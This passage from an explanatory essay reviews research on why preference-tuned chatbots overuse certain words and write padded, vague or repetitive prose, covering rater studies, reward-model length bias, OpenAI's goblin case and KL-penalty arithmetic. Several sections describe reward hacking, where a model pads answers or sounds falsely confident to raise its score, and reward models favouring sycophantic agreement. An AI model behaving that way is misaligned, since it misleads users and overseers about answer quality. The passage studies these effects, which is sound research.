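In the second step, they tested whether people prefer text containing these words. They had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, all from the same keywords. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known AI words, such as "delve" and "realm", because raters might recognise them. They scored each remaining version by how much more often the tuned model used the version's words than the base model did. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract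 and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people to choose between the versions. Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the recruits came from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, and 90% were from Africa. After removing people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

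Training can magnify a preference this small. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, the model that best meets the training objective would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. The versions in each pair differed in many words, so the effect of any one word would usually be smaller. But a preference too slight for raters to notice could still change how a model writes.

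However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. A chi-square test gave a result that would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.01), but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Each person made many of those choices, and there were only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also report a highly significant result from a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the reported test compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

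Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after collecting the data, and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to raters as an AI word.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), found something similar. The researchers recruited 201 people in India to compare ChatGPT-written abstracts with and without a set of overused words. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the abstracts without those words, but the difference was not significant. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Among the rest, they slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, again not significantly. The abstracts may have been flawed, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include particular words.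 Requiring "surpasses", for example, can make an abstract worse if the word doesn't fit the study's findings.

Both experiments took place after people had started to associate certain words with chatbots. Raters who worked for AI companies in 2022 had not yet made that association, and might have liked "delve" more. An experiment run today cannot easily measure what they preferred.

The 2024 study also roughly tests whether AI writing is typical in the sense Zhang and colleagues intend. Juzek and Ward measured how well several Llama models predicted 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them. If tuning had moved ChatGPT towards the most typical text, a base model should have predicted its abstracts better than the human ones. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 predicted them slightly worse, and the base version of Llama 3.1 predicted them slightly better. The tuned versions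 all predicted ChatGPT's text better than the human text. This suggests that tuned models share a style that is not simply the most common human style. The test is indirect, because ChatGPT had a different base model from Llama's and wrote its abstracts from short summaries.

### Whether "delve" comes from the raters' English

One popular conjecture is that words such as "delve" are more common in the varieties of English that raters speak, especially Nigerian English. If so, raters would have been choosing wording that was ordinary formal English to them and sounded strange only to readers elsewhere. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* cites a 2024 Guardian column by Alex Hern for this idea. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a news report that Nigerians berated the American author Paul Graham for claiming that only ChatGPT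 used "delve".

Juzek and Ward checked the conjecture against the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable texts from many countries. They found no sign that the overused words were especially common in any one variety of English. But most of the national collections contain only about a million words. In a large collection of mostly news text, "delve" appears about twice per million words. If Nigerians used it twice as often, a million-word collection would contain about four uses instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The study therefore doesn't support the conjecture, but it doesn't rule it out either.

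The rater experiments do not settle the question either, because all the participants in the 2025 experiment came from poorer countries and there was no comparison group from Britain or the United States. If they did prefer the overused words, the cause could have been their dialect, their age or the task. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and that almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters from any country might also favor sophisticated words when hurried. Juzek and Ward suggest that such raters may treat these words as a sign of quality because judging the content of an unfamiliar text takes longer.

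Changes between models are harder to explain if dialect is the main cause. Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o mini write abstracts from the same summaries. The rate of "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Regional varieties of English do not change that quickly. OpenAI may have hired different raters, its raters may have tired of "delve", or the company may have suppressed the word deliberately, but none of these would explain why "underscore" in particular became so common. A general taste for familiar wording does not easily explain the changes either, since people's sense of what is familiar also changes slowly.

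### Verbalized sampling

If tuning pushes a model towards the most typical answer to a request, a user can get more variety by making a request whose typical answer is itself varied. Zhang and colleagues propose a method they call verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each.

Zhang and colleagues start with a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most likely response. It gives the same joke every time a user asks for one. If the user asks for five jokes, the list is also the same every time, but a program can pick one of the five at random. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the program can use them to weight the choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in principle, the program could reproduce all the variety of the base model if the list were long enough and the probabilities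 accurate. In practice the stated probabilities may be wrong, and a list of five covers very few of the possible jokes.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each topic they collected 30 answers and calculated a diversity score, which is 100 times one minus the average similarity between answers. These are the averages across models:

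| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The main result of *Verbalized Sampling* is that diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with single requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated the quality of the answers slightly lower than with single requests. The drop was largest for stories, from 59.3 to 56.5.

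Asking for a plain list produced most of the improvement, accounting for 59% of the gain in stories, 66% in poems and 89% in jokes. Adding probabilities mattered more in human ratings of poems and stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), judges rated pairs of poems at 1.90 with single requests, 2.07 with plain lists and 2.39 with probabilities. For stories the ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. For jokes the plain list was again nearly as good as the list with probabilities, at 2.93 compared with 3.01.

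*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. The researchers asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list as many answers as they could to a set of open-ended questions, with or without probabilities. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total, so it rewards both variety and quality. After 200 answers, adding probabilities to a plain list lowered Llama's score from 26.1% to 23.8% and GPT-4o's from 24.8% to 19.6%. When the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues had done, adding probabilities raised the scores by one point or less, and GPT-4o still did much worse than with the original plain list.

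The two studies used different measures and list lengths, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that asking for several answers at once provides a large and reliable gain, while having the model state probabilities provides a smaller one that depends on the task and the model. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that, for symbolic puzzles with several valid solutions, randomly changing how the puzzle was presented broadened the answers by 23 to 25 percentage points more than verbalized sampling did in three small and medium-sized models.

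The success of lists shows that a tuned model can still produce varied answers when asked for them. This would also be true if the collapse had another cause, so it does not confirm that raters' typicality bias was responsible. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that verbalized sampling increased diversity in models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, before any raters' preferences had affected them.

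Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined this gap between what tuned models can describe and what they do. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate requests, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of requests, and when they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

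Jang and colleagues measured the error as half the sum of the differences between the intended and actual shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per request. It fell to 0.03 both when the model wrote a list of examples and when it stated probabilities. The model can therefore describe a distribution without being asked for probabilities.

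They also compared models at different stages of training. OLMo-2 is useful for this because its developers released a version from every stage. Its average error was 0.236 as a base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.411 after preference tuning with DPO. It reached 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. About 40% of the increase came before preference tuning. In Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

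Raters' preferences cannot be the only cause of this failure, since it appears in models that were never trained on them. They may still make it worse, as the increase at the DPO stage suggests. That increase could come from typicality bias, or from DPO raising the probability of preferred answers regardless of raters' taste. Choosing letters and numbers is also very different from writing prose. Zhang and colleagues' evidence does not include a more direct test, which would be to train two models on the same preference data, correct for typicality in one of them, and compare how varied their writing is.

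## Second explanation: reward models exaggerate weak or mistaken cues

Preference tuning pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would like it. According to the second explanation, this produces filler because reward models rely on features only loosely associated with good answers, and so give high scores to padded or empty prose that people do not want.

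This problem depends on errors in the reward model, unlike typicality bias. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model imitates recorded choices, which only partly capture what people want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task better.

Length is the standard example. Suppose longer answers in the training comparisons tend to contain more useful facts, and raters choose them for those facts. Length is easier to detect than usefulness, so the reward model might learn to add 0.2 points for every extra 50 words. This works fairly well on the recorded comparisons. During preference tuning, however, the assistant can get the 0.2 points by adding 50 words of either facts or padding, and padding requires no knowledge. With β = 0.1, a 0.2-point advantage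 multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by e², or about 7.4. Once most answers contain padding, length no longer indicates facts, but the reward model keeps adding the points. Developers would need new human judgements to discover the mistake.

### Early evidence on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions as a proxy for preferences. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a model, one of them under an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful.

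| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored barely higher after training, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The share for Stack may be higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

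The WebGPT figures also show the exaggeration. People chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If scores and lengths both follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.72 between them means that the reward model would choose it about 76% of the time. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how reward models learn. On most training comparisons, the models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores clearly differed, the models usually favoured the longer answer, even when raters had preferred the shorter one.

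The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Against the SFT model, the resulting assistant won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT, the answers were longer than those from length-only training but won just 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

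Balancing the data helped on one of the three datasets. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores no longer correlated with length, but they predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the scores still had a 0.62 correlation with length.

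Length bias comes partly from raters. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's verbosity partly to trainers who preferred longer answers, and *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. The second explanation can still hold if raters have this bias, as long as reward models exaggerate it.

### Correcting rankings for length and style

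Public rankings of chatbots face the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores. A chatbot can therefore rise in the ranking by writing longer answers with more formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

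P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style between their answers, and each w is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers. This ratio is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The other style features are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

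Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied a similar correction to rankings that use language models as judges.

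Such corrections are now routine but not universal. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the search ranking went back to uncorrected scores by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The French government's arena, Compar:IA, applies the correction by default. In its rankings on 27 July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

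Such large changes could mean that the correction removes a bias or that it removes real quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared rankings from about 137,000 French votes on 116 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests and does not use arena votes. Across the 38 models in both, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Correcting for formatting gave 0.703, a difference well within the margin of error, and correcting for length and language as well gave 0.635. The corrected rankings were therefore no better as a guide to capability. Better models may also write longer and better organised answers, in which case the correction penalises them for it.

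The same votes suggest how a reward model could come to overvalue length. Among answers shorter than the median of about 690 tokens, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. If a reward model learned one fixed bonus per word from both groups, it would overvalue extra words in answers that were already long. In an analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after several. The people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop, so this does not prove that closer reading weakens the effect of bold text.

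Raters may also rely less on length when they have to explain their choices. In *SocialArena* (2026), a role-playing contest where raters justified every choice, the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers were short, so they had little room for padding.

### Newer reward models

Some recent reward models have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose correctly much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse with padding, sometimes scoring a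 short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

*WorldPM* (2025) reports that length bias also declines as developers train preference models at larger scale. If the private reward models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also become less biased toward length, a simple preference for length can no longer explain much of the filler in current models' writing. The companies rarely publish these reward models, so outsiders cannot check.

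Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the length penalty did not have this effect. A likely reason is that the reward model also gave points for sounding certain, so the Llama model gained reward that way once longer answers no longer raised its score. Fein and colleagues found such a preference in all five of their reward models, which scored wrong answers higher when the answers omitted the words "I'm not entirely sure".

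Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning. None of the papers gave enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another feature. Researchers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but an assistant trained with it will write different ones. To detect a new bias, researchers need to train an assistant with the repaired model, or at least use the model to select the highest-scoring of many answers, and then check features that the repair did not target.

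Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended slightly on which language model's style an answer resembled. They measured how much more probable an answer was under each of ten language models than under the other nine, and compared this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some styles raised the reward and others lowered it. Such biases could help explain why models from different companies tend to repeat different phrases.

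### Flattery, fluff and fog

Length is only one sign of filler. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreements between people and reward models over five features of AI prose: length, structure (especially lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. In their example of vagueness, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer mentions that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

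They used 100 queries for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology, because good answers to these have to be specific. People wrote most of the vagueness questions.

GPT-4o answered each query, then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote the altered answer to reverse the change. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, which should differ mainly in the chosen feature. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would have been unfair, because rewriting can leave other traces in a text.

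Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain who had passed a recruitment site's test for AI work. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because that required specialist knowledge. They then compared the human choices with those of four reward models and three chatbots. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences.

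The study measures skew, the percentage of pairs in which a model chooses the version with more of the feature. It also measures miscalibration, the percentage in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. If people and a reward model each chose the longer answer half the time, their skews would match, but miscalibration could still be 100% if their choices differed on every pair.

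Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated correlations between the amount of a feature and the verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was −0.12 for people, a slight dislike of these features, and +0.36 for the reward model, a clear preference for them.

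These findings seem to conflict with the arena votes, in which longer answers tend to win. The difference is probably in what the extra words contain. When two chatbots answer a question independently, the longer answer often includes more information, so length was a reasonable guide to quality in the votes. It was misleading in the rewritten pairs because GPT-4o had instructions to add only length. During preference tuning, an assistant can add length without adding information whenever that raises its reward.

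### Where the mistaken preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to find out whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their training data. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, the raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could use either feature as a shortcut to predict the raters' choices.

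Reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, but the human judges chose it about as often, and miscalibration for structure was only about 13%. Jargon fits the theory better, because it had a small advantage in the training data and the reward models showed a preference for it that the human judges did not share.

Length and vagueness fit this explanation less well. Their correlations with raters' choices in the training data were similar to those among the study's human judges, who mostly preferred the shorter version. The training data therefore contained no obvious preference for length that the reward models could have exaggerated. The reward models may have learned to prefer length from combinations of features that a simple count misses, or from the language models underlying them.

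Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements avoid penalties because they are hard to prove wrong. If a specific answer makes five claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, it has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, and a rater who spots the error may reject the whole answer. A vague statement such as "Exercise supports health" carries no such risk. A reward model that cannot check facts could learn from many such rejections to give specific claims lower scores, even when they are true. This would explain a good deal of AI filler, but the study did not test it.

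The vagueness result also has two weaknesses. The judges were the researchers, who expected reward models to wrongly favour vague answers. Making an answer vaguer may also have changed its structure. In one of the paper's examples, about research on clarification questions, the vague version covers eight labelled topics while the specific version is ordinary prose. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness could therefore be a preference for lists.

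People and reward models also preferred sycophantic answers at similar overall rates, though they often disagreed about particular pairs. The chatbots acting as judges were much more biased, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those queries concerned opinions. Agreement is a clearer fault when users state something false, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of such prompts.

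### A partial repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. These examples taught the reward models to associate the feature with rejected answers. They used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, and the reward models' scores on a general test hardly changed.

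Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement came mostly from two features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
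| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. After the repair, reward models chose long answers less often, but they were hardly better at predicting which long answers people liked. For structure, their choices had matched people's fairly well from the start, so pushing them away from lists could only reduce that agreement.

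The researchers' results show that examples can reduce a reward model's mistaken preference for vague answers on a fixed set of pairs. They did not train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so it remains untested whether an assistant would then write more specific prose or find some other way to raise its score.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This is the best-documented case of a reward changing the prose of a widely used chatbot.

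OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

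The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to avoid taking weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate in Nerdy answers was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

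(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions could explain some of this, since a playful writer may well mention goblins, but OpenAI suspected the training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though that percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

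OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Reusing the model's own writing probably spread the habit further. Developers often include a model's answers in the data for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples uses these words more readily, and its answers can then add more of them to the next round of training data.

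OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore instructed the model in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's query clearly calls for it. This instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, suppresses the words without changing what the model learned.

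OpenAI's evidence for the cause is strong but incomplete. The company found the biased reward, watched the habit grow during training and found the words in later training data. It does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have measured how much of the habit came from that reward. The habit's return in GPT-5.5 does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the recycled examples either, because the model began training before OpenAI had dealt with either one.

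### From goblins to ordinary filler

The goblin case shows that a reward can spread a verbal habit that neither developers nor users asked for. Companies revise their rewards between models, and each revision could favour different words by accident. That would explain why "underscore" replaced "delve" within a few years and why most tells are each specific to one company's models.

But the goblin mentions were unusually easy to trace. The word is rare, so a small push produced a large relative increase, and two-thirds of the mentions came from one setting that few people used. Phrases such as "this matters" appear in answers of every kind, and no company has published a similar audit for them. A reward could have caused them, but so equally could the example answers or the raters' own taste.

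Filler would also be harder to remove than goblins. OpenAI could filter out goblins without making many answers worse, because few answers need one. But length, structure and general statements often help the reader, and a reward model that penalised them everywhere would repeat the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found. The Nerdy reward also had the narrow purpose of encouraging a personality, so a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer may make different mistakes.

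The Nerdy reward may not have misjudged the individual answers. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", and people comparing two playful answers might have chosen the one with the goblin. Users objected because the creatures kept appearing, and a reward that scores each answer separately cannot measure repetition across answers.

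## Third explanation: training judges one answer at a time and concentrates on the winner

A reader can like a feature in one text without wanting it in every text. Suppose a magazine editor receives two versions of every article, one that opens with an anecdote and one that opens with a plain statement. The editor slightly prefers the anecdote each time and prints that version, so every article opens with an anecdote. Each decision was reasonable, but the magazine is monotonous, and the editor might have chosen a mixture if offered one.

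Raters are in the same position as the editor. They see only two answers to one prompt, so they cannot mark a phrase down for appearing in thousands of the model's other answers. According to the third explanation, this is enough to make a model's writing repetitive, even if raters have no bias towards familiar wording and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

The reward model has the same limitation, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reward in RLHF does not account for diversity. Only the KL penalty can make a mixture of answers score higher than a single top-scoring answer given every time. How much variety the penalty preserves depends largely on its strength, β.

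### How a slight preference becomes a near certainty

Zhang and colleagues' argument about typicality used the formula for the model that best meets the training objective. Written in full, with Z(x) as the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, it is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this is the solution by rewriting the objective as:

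β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Maximising the objective therefore moves the model towards π*, and a perfectly trained model is only as varied as π*.

To compare two answers, A and B, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, leaving:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A and B differ only in their opening sentence, and raters prefer A's opening 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. If the two openings were equally likely before tuning, the model will use A's about 88% of the time afterward. With β = 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds by about 55, and A's share reaches 98%.

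The table gives A's share for other preferences and penalties, again starting from equal probabilities:

| Raters preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO. In that range, a preference that most raters would hardly notice can determine nearly every answer.

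The same arithmetic could produce tells. If β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.46 can make a rare phrase about 100 times as common, even though an answer with that advantage would win only 61% of comparisons. The phrase doesn't have to be typical, so this explanation can account for overused words that are rare in human writing, which typicality bias has trouble explaining. It is also compatible with each company's models overusing different phrases, because small differences between companies' raters or reward models could grow into large differences in wording. But it doesn't predict which phrases will become overused.

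### What the calculation leaves out

The example with two openings makes the effect look larger than it often would be. If A competed with nine other openings, each as likely as A at the start and each losing to A 55% of the time, A's share would rise from 10% to 45% with β = 0.1, and to 86% with β = 0.05. A would still become the most common opening, but with β = 0.1 more than half of the answers would open differently.

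Whole answers rarely start out equally likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, drew pairs of answers from two small models and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suggest length may be responsible, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. A sevenfold change in the odds matters little if one answer started out a million times as likely as the other, so the calculation applies best to a choice of phrase within otherwise similar answers.

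The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The example uses rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a developer who rescales them before training will get different results from the same β.

Training may also stop before the model reaches the solution, which would leave the model closer to its starting point and preserve more variety. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI stops training early.

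The penalty in a developer's code may also differ from the one in the formula. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the common ways of doing this. Subtracting the simplest estimate from the reward produces the right updates on average. Putting the same estimate into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, produces updates that average to zero, as if there were no penalty. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for maths and coding, puts a different estimate into the loss, and its updates also depart from the intended objective, so the formula is at best an approximation for models trained this way.

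### Raters with different tastes

If answer A beats answer B 55% of the time, every rater may slightly prefer A, or 55% of raters may always choose A and 45% always choose B. The reward model learns the same difference in score between A and B in either case. If the raters have firm but different tastes, the tuned model will neglect a large minority.

Slocum and colleagues analysed this problem as a kind of election. For two possible answers, where a share p of raters prefers answer y, they proved that the best model under the objective satisfies:

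π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, tuning raises the shares to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, and both start out equally likely, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to vocabulary. People with no strong preference between two synonyms will use both, but the tuned model will use the same one almost every time.

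Pooling raters' preferences can favour a style that is nobody's first choice, even when those preferences are recorded accurately. In a simple example, raters fall into three equally large groups. One likes jokes best, one likes stark factual openings and one likes lyrical description, but each group's second choice is a bland, friendly introduction. The bland version beats each of the others two-thirds of the time, because two of the three groups prefer it. With β = 0.1 and four styles that start out equally likely, the tuned model would write the bland introduction 99.7% of the time. Real tastes are less neatly divided than in this example.

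However, some disagreement among raters is error, and in those cases following the majority improves the answers. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a public collection of preferences, and note that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. If one rater in five misreads a question, a model that always gives the majority's answer is better than one that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A developer cannot tell from a win rate alone whether the minority made a mistake or had a different taste.

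Slocum and colleagues also tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on HH-RLHF and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often named the doctor Amelia. When they changed the objective to reward variety more strongly, the names became more varied. This suggests that the objective contributed to the repetition, although the model's earlier instruction tuning may also have narrowed its choice of names.

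### Why common settings lead to concentrated answers

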